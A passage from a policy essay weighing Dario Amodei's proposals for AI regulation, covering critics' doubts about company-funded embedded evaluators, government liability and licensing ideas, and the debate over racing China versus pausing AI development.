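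Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company and paid a fraction of what its engineers earn, he says, may end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can take away any authority over it held by METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator.

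Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported in November, so its commitment is more than a promise. But the commitment is voluntary, and Karpf's objection will still apply until a law requires companies to give evaluators this access.

Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked governments in September to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In November he proposed that the government be able to block both the training and the release of dangerous models, and that companies remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on liability and on letting states pass stricter laws than Congress. Karpf would still have reason to ask who drafts the details, because if the companies choose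 the measure of capability and the first limit, they will have set the pace even if a government agency enforces it.

### Fixed risks and fixed rivals

Amodei opens his November essay by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In January he had gone further, calling the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. It is fair to ask whether he thinks the same way about competition.

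Among American companies, he largely treats rivals' behavior as something a developer can change. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He also admits that being in front speeds up the whole field, which many executives would not admit.

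He treats China as much less open to influence, though his position has shifted. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop. By September he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with them "to the extent this is possible". But in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't show that one would fail if governments seriously tried to arrange it.

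Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. This plan could waste part of a lead that Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months. But Lifland treats China's response as something to find out, as Amodei does with the risk of disaster.

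Mowshowitz accepts much of what Amodei writes about China, including that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but he objects to Anthropic's own part in the race. He thinks the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to run both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can still raise others' standards from second place.

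Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on how much influence a company gains by being first and how much it speeds up its rivals by staying ahead, and Amodei estimates neither. The delay may provide a little evidence on both if Anthropic loses some of its lead this winter. If its rivals keep copying its safety practices even then, Amodei would have less reason to insist on being in front.
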